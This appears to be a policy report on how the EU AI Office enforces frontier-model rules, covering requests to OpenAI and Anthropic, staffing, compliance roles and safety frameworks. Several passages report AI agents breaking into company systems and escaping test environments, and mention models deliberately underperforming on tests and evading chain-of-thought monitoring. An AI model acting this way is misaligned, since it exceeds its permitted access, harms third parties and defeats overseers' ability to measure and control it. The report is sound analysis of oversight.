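In the year before enforcement began, the European Commission held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they could improve their work on systemic risks, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler, who saw the process from the companies' side, called the approach very cooperative. The AI Office also set up a taskforce with the signatories of the Code of Practice, which first met on 30 January 2026.

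These talks continued after enforcement began. The Commission calls them its "first tool of choice", plans to intensify them and says it may use its formal powers where they prove insufficient. Unlike the structured dialogues in the Act, they need not precede any formal step. If supervision has changed what frontier-risk units test, it may well have done so through these talks, since their stated aim was to improve the companies' practices and they took place while the companies were still implementing the Code. But neither side has published an account of what any particular company changed as a result.

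In one disagreement that became public, the EU sought access to Anthropic's model Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. After revelations about Mythos, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen replied that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

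Anthropic made its offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. The delay shows how little the EU could do if a developer was slow to cooperate. It does not show how Anthropic would have responded to a formal request with a deadline and a possible fine, or whether the company objected to EU officials in particular, since it may have limited access to the model for security or commercial reasons.

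### The July incidents

In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) called it the first reported case of its kind. Days later, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

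The Commission had been in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, although the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, complained to Soares that Europe's response to the OpenAI incident had been "silence". On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that each company had informed them privately before the incidents became public. The companies were going to send more information, and the officials would then consider whether to "follow up more formally".

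The briefings took place just before the AI Office could fine anyone, although the duty to report serious incidents had applied for a year. They show that both companies had a working channel to the regulator and were willing to share bad news through it. The companies may also have wanted the regulator to hear the news from them before it appeared in the press. The officials gave no details of what the companies said, so the briefings provide little evidence of how thoroughly the companies had investigated.

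### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler dates them to Monday 24 August, which is consistent with Euractiv's report on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because Euractiv had already reported the requests. Virkkunen posted on LinkedIn about the Commission's enforcement goals that weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, and Mondaq may have taken the date from her post.

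Reports also differ on which requests went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv and Mondaq give this figure for the questions about copyright and training data, and treat the safety questions separately. The Commission said on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, but did not break the requests down by subject. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said they mostly concerned safety and copyright.

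Mätzler's account helps to reconcile these versions. He writes that providers of general-purpose models received requests and that those whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Only a few companies have systemic-risk models, so it is likely that more than 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright or training data but far fewer had to answer questions about safety. The Commission has not said how many companies received the safety questions.

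In the safety requests, according to Virkkunen's description to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, through cybersecurity and the physical protection of infrastructure;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

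Virkkunen said some providers did not receive requests because the Commission had already had "very close" dialogue with them. Mondaq similarly reports that the copyright requests went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. A formal letter may therefore mean that the AI Office knew too little about a company, not that it suspected a breach. A developer that received no letter may have answered the same questions in a meeting months earlier, so much of the regulator's influence could predate 24 August.

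Christoph had suggested in May that the AI Office could begin by asking every signatory to show how it was meeting its commitments. This would have given officials a baseline for comparing companies, and might have revealed gaps in how they applied the Code before those gaps became accepted practice. From Virkkunen's account, it seems the AI Office wrote to only some signatories. That saves effort for both officials and companies, but it leaves the AI Office with letters from some companies and notes of conversations with others, which are harder to compare.

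Some of these questions would take a frontier-risk unit more work than others. The security team would answer most of the question about theft. A unit that manages outside evaluators should already know what access they had, and if its company has signed the Code, much of that information belongs in the Model Report. The question about outside recommendations is harder, because a good answer requires a record of what the evaluators advised, what the developer did in response and why it rejected any of the advice. A company without such a record might start keeping one, and its researchers might then find it more awkward to ignore advice. It could also have someone write an account afterwards without changing how it handles advice.

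Virkkunen went further on outside testing than the Act does. She told journalists in Lisbon in November that companies with very capable models are obliged to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it, and the Code lets a company go without them if it can justify this. Her remark is not a legal ruling, but she is in charge of the AI Office, so a developer that relies only on its own staff has reason to expect objections.

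### The November questions

The companies answered the August requests, and in early November the AI Office was still analysing their replies. On Friday 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen revealed this a few days later while attending the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. ECO reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had escaped.

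Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. The officials said in July that both companies had informed them before going public, but they were speaking about the incidents disclosed that month, whereas Virkkunen was speaking about several months and other companies as well. Their accounts seem to conflict, but both could be right if the companies reported the largest incidents promptly and others late or not at all.

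She also offered an explanation that matters more for frontier-risk work: the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, lawyers could not answer the November questions from existing files. Somebody would have to search the logs of past tests for unnoticed escapes and decide which counted as incidents. A serious search might also reveal weaknesses in a developer's monitoring. The November questions therefore show more clearly than the August requests how a regulator could create technical work, although the companies may already have begun such a search for their own reasons.

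The AI Office's questions of 6 November came fourteen weeks after officials said on 31 July that they might follow up more formally. In the meantime, as far as the public record shows, OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate and change their practices without facing formal questions from the AI Office about the incidents. The August requests touched on related subjects, such as AI systems stealing a model, but Virkkunen described them as questions about safeguards in general.

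Her public remarks in the autumn also give some idea of her priorities. According to cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site, she said the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, but warned that terrorists might one day use powerful models or that someone might use them to develop biological weapons. She also said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, and that competition could push companies to release products they had not tested enough. These remarks do not bind developers, but a company that publishes an alarming assessment of its own model now has to consider how the regulator might use it.

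### Whether the Act covers models before release

The July incidents happened during tests, and developers test some models before they go on sale. It is disputed whether the AI Act applies to a model before its release. The answer may determine whether the AI Office has the right to demand incident reports, documents or access for such a model.

A developer could try to resist such a demand by citing Article 2, which applies the law to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this wording in the Act as recently amended. A model that only the company's own researchers can use has not reached the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities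 before they are placed on the market". The developer could argue that if an unreleased model falls outside this definition, Article 55 does not apply to it and the Commission cannot demand access to it under Article 92.

The developer might also cite the exemption for models developed solely for scientific research, but would find this hard to claim for a model it intended to sell.

The argument for wider coverage begins with recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes it in full. The recital excludes models used before their release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, but a company must still comply once it places such a model on the market. The Act's definition omits the word "sole". On the recital's narrower reading, a company that used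 an unreleased model for its everyday business, such as writing software for a product, could not rely on the exclusion.

Other provisions imply that the Act has effect before release. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission's guidelines count the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. The AI Office may ask about a company's internal testing before requesting access to a model. The procedural rules also allow the Commission to prevent a company from making a model available on the market.

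The last of these is weaker evidence than it appears. "Making available" can include continuing to supply a model that is already on sale, so the rule does not necessarily concern unreleased models. The Commission also cannot use procedural rules to extend the Act, and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* noted that the Commission's draft created no new substantive obligations. The Next Web's statement that the Commission can now demand to evaluate models before their release in the EU therefore goes beyond what the Act clearly provides.

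Whether the Commission can examine how a company tested a model probably depends on what happens to the model. Its case is strong if the company later sells the model in the EU, because the company must assess the risks before release and keep records of how it did so. The case is also fairly strong for a test version of a model already on sale, since the Commission treats later versions from the same provider as the same model. It is weakest for a model that the company never releases and only its own researchers use, though such a model could still break out of a test and damage another company's systems.

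OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the July incidents anyway, so the Commission did not have to compel them. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies always have to report an incident, and made no exception for models in testing. Her statement does not settle the legal question. Nor does the companies' cooperation, because a developer may prefer to report voluntarily and save its legal argument for a case where it has more to lose.

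### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's reply to Müller. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A Commission official later told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

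At the end of July the Commission presented plans for 38 more posts. McNeil described an expansion already under way, with a new team that would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed the posts and that they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. By her account, the AI Office could not count on the extra staff when the August replies arrived.

Critics consider the AI Office too small for its task. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Christoph calls the AI Office "significantly underresourced" and says qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. He also notes that the Digital Omnibus, the recent package of amendments to the Act, makes the same officials responsible for many AI systems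 as well as models.

Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety and compliance teams had 72 people between them in July. If all 38 new posts went to those teams, they would have 110 people, 50 short of the recommendation. This comparison understates the gap, because the compliance team also has duties unrelated to general-purpose models.

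The Commission's answer is partly to point to proposed new posts, which it says will allow the AI Office to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". The Office can also draw on ENISA and on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, had been appointed Lead Scientific Adviser, whose work will include helping with model testing and evaluation. The Commission also introduced a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations. An insider's report could direct officials to a problem they would otherwise miss in hundreds of pages of company documents.

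Outside experts and informants let the AI Office do more than its staff numbers suggest, but its officials still have to read each Model Report, notice what is missing and pursue it with the company. Having few staff also gives officials a reason to rely on dialogue and on developers' own test results, because evaluating a model themselves would take far more time. They may therefore ask a frontier-risk team for many explanations but seldom check its results independently.

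The pace of enforcement so far does not prove that the AI Office is short of staff. The Office was still analysing the August replies about eleven weeks after it sent the requests, but the companies' deadlines are not public, so it may have had the replies for much less time. Christoph's account of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers a rough comparison. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and then against several other companies. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, even though the team in charge was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases.

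Politics may also slow the Commission down. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, another EU technology law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with tariffs. Before enforcement of the AI Act began, SaferAI and other organisations wrote to the Commission, urging it to use its new powers with "confidence and resolve". Touzet said they wanted this on record before the first decisions because she expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Three months after enforcement began, Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the first step is always a request for information, and that the Commission could also open investigations.

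## Who does the regulator-facing work inside the companies

The AI Office addresses its questions to a company, and the company decides which employees answer them. The Code of Practice and the AI Act require companies to have a few specific roles, and published safety frameworks name the executives and committees that approve a model's release. Job advertisements give more detail about the other staff involved, often including the teams they would work with. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the advertisements mostly assign contact with regulators to lawyers and compliance staff. OpenAI's advertisement for the head of its frontier-risk unit does not mention regulators.

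### Four responsibilities for systemic risk

Measure 8.1, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, tells signatories to define who is responsible for four things:

- oversight of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks;
- ownership, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents;
- support and monitoring of that work;
- assurance, which means checking for the board or a similar body that the company's measures are adequate.

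A company can divide these responsibilities among its board, senior executives, operational teams and auditors however suits its structure. The measure describes one arrangement that normally counts as compliance. A board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and a head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance.

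Under the model arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. A company that breaks this condition is no longer presumed to have fulfilled the measure, but it can still argue that its own structure does so. The wording for smaller companies does not include the condition.

The condition matters to frontier-risk units because the Code lists risk assessment among the monitoring executive's tasks. Under that arrangement, the people who test a model for dangerous capabilities would probably report to someone with no product to launch. If they reported to the head of research instead, their manager would want both a more capable model and test results that allowed its release.

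Measure 8.2 makes management responsible for overseeing the resources given to everyone with an assigned responsibility. It sets no minimum, so a frontier-risk unit could use it to argue for more chips but could not cite a required amount. Because the measure doesn't cover only testers, a company could count extra spending on compliance staff towards it without giving its testers anything.

Some developers had divided responsibility for release decisions before the Code existed. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared companies' frameworks with the Code, using policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had published that spring. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made release decisions, which then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in the company's governance. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations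 that leaders could reject, and a board committee could reverse the leaders' decision.

The same comparison found less in other frameworks. Google DeepMind relied on several internal councils. Meta, which has not signed the Code, did not specify which leaders would decide. xAI, which has signed the safety chapter, named "risk owners" but no body to oversee them. Companies have since replaced some of these documents, and xAI may have told the AI Office more in the confidential version of its Framework. The frameworks also deal with who makes decisions about a model and contain little about who explains them to a regulator.

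### The authorised representative

The AI Act directly creates one regulator-facing role, the authorised representative, whom a provider based outside the EU must appoint inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that EU rules on data protection, online platforms and medical devices contain similar requirements, so large American technology companies should know the arrangement well. Mistral does not need a representative because it is based in France.

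According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 54, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, supplies information on request and cooperates with the AI Office. The AI Office may write to the representative instead of the provider, so a question about a model's tests could go to a representative in Dublin when the people who ran the tests are in San Francisco.

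The representative must also verify that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its duties, including those under Article 55. To do this properly for a model with systemic risk, it would need the evaluation results and someone who could judge them. Without that expertise, it would probably have to rely on the frontier-risk unit's own account.

The representative must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. Article 54 does not require the representative to be independent of the provider, so a developer could apparently appoint its own European subsidiary. A subsidiary seems unlikely to resign over its parent's conduct. An outside firm could resign more easily, but it would know less about what happened inside the company.

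### What Anthropic advertised for

Anthropic was advertising for a *Regulatory Programs Manager* on 3 July 2025, a week before the Code appeared. The manager would work in Dublin, maintain compliance documents and coordinate replies to regulators' inquiries, audits and investigations. The job covered privacy, content moderation, online safety and copyright as well as AI regulation. The advertisement listed lawyers, engineers and product teams among the people the manager would work with, but no team responsible for testing dangerous capabilities.

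By spring 2026 Anthropic wanted more specialised staff. Its job advert *AI Compliance Officer*, online in early May, describes a "dedicated owner" for compliance with frontier AI rules. The officer, also based in Dublin, would report to the Head of Integrity & Compliance, present risks to the board and eventually lead a small team. The role includes some "second-line" controls. In corporate risk management, the first line is the staff whose work creates a risk, and the second line sets rules for that work and checks it.

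This officer would work with the Responsible Scaling team, the closest thing to a frontier-risk unit in the advertisement. The team is named after Anthropic's safety framework. The officer would be an "accountable reviewer" of documents for regulators, but the advertisement does not say who writes them. The officer would also keep a log of contacts with regulators, and Anthropic's regulatory lawyers would share responsibility for the contacts themselves. The advertisement lists familiarity with how AI systems are built as an advantage but does not require it, so the officer would probably need technical staff to supply or explain much of the documents' content.

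Anthropic's job posting for *Regulatory Counsel, Content & Frontier AI Regulation*, online in late April 2026, gives the fullest description of contact with the AI Office. The lawyer, based in Dublin, would help with notifications, structured dialogues, requests for information and codes of practice. One duty is to turn the company's positions on frontier AI compliance into submissions to regulators and bring the regulators' expectations "back into our substantive work". If supervision changes what Anthropic tests, it could do so partly through this person.

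However, the job is mainly about regulating online content, and the minimum qualifications require depth in that field. On the AI Act, the lawyer would work with a separate Frontier AI Regulatory Counsel, who presumably knows the technical side better. The lawyer's seniority is also unclear, because the advertisement's introduction describes leading non-contentious work with regulators, while its list of duties describes supporting that work. The advertisement lists the Safeguards and Security teams as partners, but not Research or Responsible Scaling.

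Europe is only part of the reason for this hiring, and Anthropic would probably have needed many of these people even without the AI Act. The compliance officer's advertisement mentions California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as well as the AI Act. Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel*, a US post that had closed by July 2026, covered AI rules worldwide. In August, Anthropic was looking for a lawyer on US AI regulation who would also contribute to AI Act work, and that advertisement did name Research as a partner. Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation*, which appears to describe the same post, includes safety frameworks, model documentation and incident reporting.

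Anthropic also recruits people to influence the rules. For its *Policy Counsel, EMEA* role, it values experience in advocacy and drafting policy positions. The Dublin regulatory counsel would do some of this work too, because the duties include helping policy lawyers before legislation passes. An AI Office official could therefore deal with the same person about a test result and about a proposal to weaken the testing rules.

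### What OpenAI advertised for

OpenAI's *Senior Legal Program Manager* advertisement, posted on 30 May 2025, closely resembles Anthropic's first advertisement. Both jobs include supporting "regulatory inquiries, audits, and investigations by coordinating responses". Either one company borrowed from the other or both used a common template, which is a reason not to read too much into a single phrase in any advertisement. OpenAI's job was in its Legal team in San Francisco and covered regulation in the United States, Europe and Asia.

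OpenAI later advertised a more senior post, *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance*, which was online on 28 August 2026. The company wanted a "primary legal expert" on the AI Act and on EU and British rules for online platforms. The lawyer would belong to the AI Product Counsel team, work with Safety, Security and other teams, and design compliance programmes. Contact with regulators is the last duty listed, and only "as needed". OpenAI may have other lawyers who deal with the AI Office regularly.

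OpenAI wanted its expert in San Francisco, with a licence to practise in California, whereas Anthropic wanted its two specialists in Dublin at least three days a week. A lawyer in Dublin can speak to officials in Brussels during a normal working day, which is harder from San Francisco because it is nine hours behind. But a lawyer in Dublin cannot visit the researchers as easily, and may know them mainly through video calls.

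The most relevant technical role is OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, who leads the company's frontier-risk unit. According to a job advertisement online in December 2025, the head is responsible for capability evaluations, threat models (accounts of how a danger could lead to harm) and the coordination of safeguards. The head must also make sure that test results inform launch decisions, and revise the Preparedness Framework as new risks, capabilities or "external expectations" emerge. That phrase could cover regulators' expectations, but also those of customers or the public. The unit works with research, product and governance teams, and the advertisement does not mention lawyers or the AI Office.

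This omission is some evidence that OpenAI did not see dealing with regulators as a central part of the job. It is weaker evidence about what the job involves, because companies advertising senior technical posts emphasise what will attract technical people, and dealing with regulators is unlikely to.

OpenAI also employs coordinators inside its safety organisation. On 13 May 2026 it advertised for a *Program Manager, Safety* in Safety Systems, the same part of the company as Preparedness. The manager gathers input from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff for safety reviews. The listing for *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards* describes managers who turn safety commitments into working systems and coordinate with legal and policy teams. These managers could collect most of what a regulator wants without interrupting every researcher, although their main purpose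 is to help OpenAI make its own decisions.

OpenAI has a separate Compliance team. OpenAI's *Compliance Program Manager* describes the team as working with Legal, Security, People and Finance, which suggests that it spends much of its time on ordinary corporate compliance.

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI listed 817 openings, including 13 in Safety Systems and three in Legal with "compliance" or "regulatory" in their titles. These listings suggest that the company was recruiting more people for safety work than for legal work on regulation, but one listing can cover several hires, and the counts exclude people already doing the work. One Safety Systems opening was for a research programme manager in "Frontier Assurance". Assurance is one of the Code's four responsibilities, but the title alone does not establish that the job is connected to the Code.

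The six posts with the fullest descriptions compare as follows:

| Company and post | Seen online | Place | Team or manager | Contact with regulators | Link to the frontier-risk unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Regulatory Programs Manager | July 2025 | Dublin | Not stated | Coordinates replies | None named |
| Anthropic, Regulatory Counsel | April 2026 | Dublin | Not stated | Helps with dialogues, requests and notifications | None named, but works with Safeguards |
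| Anthropic, AI Compliance Officer | May 2026 | Dublin | Head of Integrity & Compliance | Reviews documents and keeps the log | Works with Responsible Scaling |
| OpenAI, Senior Legal Program Manager | May 2025 | San Francisco | Legal | Coordinates replies | None named |
| OpenAI, Head of Preparedness | December 2025 | Not stated | Safety Systems | None mentioned | Leads the unit |
| OpenAI, Senior Counsel | August 2026 | San Francisco | AI Product Counsel | "As needed" | Works with Safety |

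### Whether anyone does these jobs

An advertisement does not show whether the company filled the post. On an Irish job site, Anthropic's AI Compliance Officer listing dated 12 August 2026 had the same reference number as its listing dated 12 June. If the post was still vacant in August, Anthropic had no dedicated officer less than two weeks before the AI Office sent its first formal requests. But job sites sometimes renew old listings automatically, and Anthropic could have given the work to existing staff in the meantime.

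Job advertisements also disappear, which makes it hard to trace how these roles have changed. The web address where OpenAI once advertised for a European AI Safety Policy Lead now leads to its general list of openings. It is unclear from the title alone whether that person would have explained OpenAI's tests to officials or lobbied them over the AI Act.

The largest companies may show the fewest public signs of who does this work. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have dealt with EU regulators over competition and privacy for many years, and they could give AI Act work to the same departments without advertising a new post. There is a hint of this in Google's framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that the bodies that could approve Google DeepMind's response to a dangerous capability included a Trust & Compliance Council for the wider company. Mistral and xAI have far fewer staff,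 so the same people may test a model and write to the regulator.

### How a request might pass through a company

The company, dates and problem in the following case are invented. The case is based on the duties in the advertisements and on advice from the law firm WSGR, which in August 2026 told developers to decide in advance who would be responsible for a request, when to escalate it, and how to review the law and check the facts.

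On 11 January 2027, the AI Office writes to an American developer to ask what access external evaluators had to its newest model. The reply is due in four weeks. The developer's authorised representative in Dublin receives the letter and forwards it to the regulatory lawyer, who checks the request's legal basis and scope and asks officials whether "access" includes the model's chain of thought. A compliance officer logs the letter and assigns the work.

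The lawyer cannot answer the question from the contracts alone, so the compliance officer asks the frontier-risk unit which version of the model the evaluators used, how long they had it, what tools they had, and whether anyone restricted what they could publish. A programme manager in the unit finds most of the answers, and the researcher who worked with the evaluators provides the rest.

The company's Model Report says the evaluators had 20 business days with the version that had the fewest safeguards. The access logs show that this version was offline for six of those days, leaving 14. The researcher knew about the interruption but had never seen that part of the report. The compliance officer found the discrepancy while comparing the draft reply with the logs.

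The lawyer might want to reply with the contract's 20 days and leave out the interruption, but the AI Office could treat that answer as misleading, which is itself grounds for a fine. The researcher might want to explain that the evaluators finished their main tests anyway. The executive who monitors systemic risk approves a reply that gives both figures and corrects the Model Report. The lawyer sends it on 5 February, the last Friday before the deadline.

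In this case the researcher may have spent only two or three days on the request. It could lead the unit to record interruptions and give evaluators extra days to make up for them, which would improve the next round of testing. Or the company could simply write "up to 20 business days" in its next report.

A compliance officer who is accountable for a document according to the job advertisement may still be unable to overrule a chief scientist who wants to leave out an embarrassing result. Studies of risk and compliance officers in other industries are better evidence than job advertisements of who tends to win such disagreements.

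A serious incident would leave much less time for this sequence. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of Measure 9.3, signatories have five days to send an initial report after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's escape. They have two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. The first report must describe the chain of events as far as the company knows it, and a root-cause analysis can follow.

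Technical staff would have to start on an incident report at once. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Even with good compliance staff, a frontier-risk unit could spend months explaining a single model escape to the Office.

### Do liaison staff shield researchers or separate them from the regulator?

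Specialist staff could save the frontier-risk unit time. A lawyer can interpret a request, a compliance officer can collect the documents, and the researchers need only supply facts that nobody else has. The researchers may already have written much of the material for internal use. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's Preparedness team compiled a report for the Safety Advisory Group on GPT-5's safeguards. Someone else could adapt such a report for the AI Office fairly quickly.

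Compliance staff also create work for other people. Anthropic's officer would regularly test controls, prepare the company for inspections and be responsible for training on regulation. Researchers might have to attend that training, record more of their decisions and show that they had followed each control. Some of these records could improve the tests, and Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep many of them anyway. But keeping them takes time, and the person who designs a control may not notice how much.

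Alternatively, these staff may separate researchers from the regulator. Suppose an official doubts that a test would detect a model that was deliberately underperforming. The official tells a lawyer in Dublin, the lawyer tells the compliance officer, and the compliance officer asks the unit to "clarify the methodology". The unit adds a paragraph to the report but doesn't change the test. If the official had spoken directly to the researchers, they might have agreed on a better test in an hour.

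The advertisements give this worry some support. Anthropic's Frontier AI Regulatory Counsel, the lawyer with the clearest role in reporting the AI Office's expectations back to the company, is not listed as working with the Responsible Scaling team. But lists of partner teams are rarely complete, and the counsel may speak to that team every day. Anthropic's compliance officer would work with it directly. OpenAI's senior counsel would work with Safety and translate legal duties into "practical product and operational requirements", which could include changes to testing.

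Both accounts may be true of the same person. A lawyer who saves researchers from reading every letter also decides which parts of the letters they hear about. This matters little when officials ask how documents are stored, but much more when they ask why a test produced a surprising result. The company then has good reason to bring a researcher into the meeting, if only because the lawyer might give a wrong answer. Judging by the advertisements, lawyers and compliance staff probably shield the unit from most routine correspondence. Whether they also filter out technical criticism depends on who attends the meetings and who reads the original letters, which the advertisements do not show.

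Researchers can also bypass the liaison staff. Measure 8.3 asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and one of its examples is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. A researcher who thought a reply had misled the AI Office could report it through the Commission's confidential channel. Few would do so over the wording of a paragraph, but the possibility gives company lawyers another reason to show researchers the draft.

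## Whether published safety frameworks changed after the Code

Several developers published safety frameworks before the Code appeared on 10 July 2025 and have revised them since. The revisions that matter most to a frontier-risk team change a test, a threshold or a rule for releasing a model, not just the description of the team's work.

### What companies already did

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for passages in companies' public documents that were relevant to each measure in the third draft of the Code. They searched the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies (*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*).

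Later compliance is therefore weak evidence that the Code changed a company's practices. If a company tested its models for help with biological weapons in 2024 and reports the same test to the AI Office in 2026, the Code has added reporting but no new testing. However, the study did not assess whether any company complied with the third draft, and a passage relevant to a measure might cover only part of it. The final Code also differs from that draft.

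The basic design of these frameworks is older than the Code. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a developer piloted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies. Every policy METR studied in August 2024 already used capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards.

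Companies also influenced the Code. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, all the Western frontier developers took part in the drafting, which included more than ten workshops with model providers. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, it wrote that the Code advanced values the company had long championed. If a company's framework closely matches the Code, the drafters may therefore have copied the company.

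The best places to look for EU influence are where the Code required something a company did not already do. One example is harmful manipulation. The Code requires signatories to assess it for every systemic-risk model, but some leading developers' frameworks did not cover it in early 2025.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and kept its existing safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said the new framework applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. If so, the new framework should change little for OpenAI's frontier-risk team.

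The framework's treatment of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological weapons supports this. It sorts models into three tiers for each risk. A Tier 2 cyber model could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, while a Tier 3 model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. The wording of Tiers 2 and 3 closely follows the "High" and "Critical" levels in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A team that already tests for those levels needs no new test to place a model in a tier.

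The loss-of-control tiers contain more new material. They cover a model's ability to deceive people, evade monitoring and improve itself. At Tier 2, for example, a model can reliably escape detection by several evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. Measuring this could require new tests. But OpenAI describes these tiers, apart from the parts on self-improvement, as "exploratory" and expects that they may change substantially.

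OpenAI changed its framework least on harmful manipulation, although the Code called for the most change there. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the risk categories in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which do not include manipulation, with the Code's. OpenAI's new framework defines manipulation and gives influence operations and election interference as examples, but has no tiers for this risk. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks.

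OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence operations, because the harm depends on how many accounts the operators run and whom they reach, and testing the model alone cannot measure either. But a test could still measure whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one. Measure 4.1 of the Code also calls for measurable thresholds for each systemic risk a company identifies, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

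OpenAI has publicly added a description of manipulation risk but no threshold for it, and has explained why it prefers not to rely on a pre-release test. The public framework is only a summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office a manipulation tier in the confidential version.

The framework adds more detail on governance. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the company's systemic-risk models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once a year, and the legal department oversees changes to it. If OpenAI finds it has not followed the Code, it will draw up a plan to correct this.

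These arrangements create compliance work and give an Irish board a formal role, but they do not show that the board influences releases. The new framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides to deploy a model. The Head of Preparedness, the General Counsel, the Chief Compliance Officer and several others may propose changes to the new framework. This gives the frontier-risk unit some input into the document for regulators, but its own policy still governs most of its work.

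### Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy

Anthropic had divided its documents in the same way five months earlier. On 19 December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) linked the framework to SB 53, the California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic described the document as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements".

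According to the announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI models; and loss of control. It sets capability tiers for these risks and explains how Anthropic reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Anthropic wrote that much of this had evolved from practices it had followed for years, so most of the document probably describes existing work.

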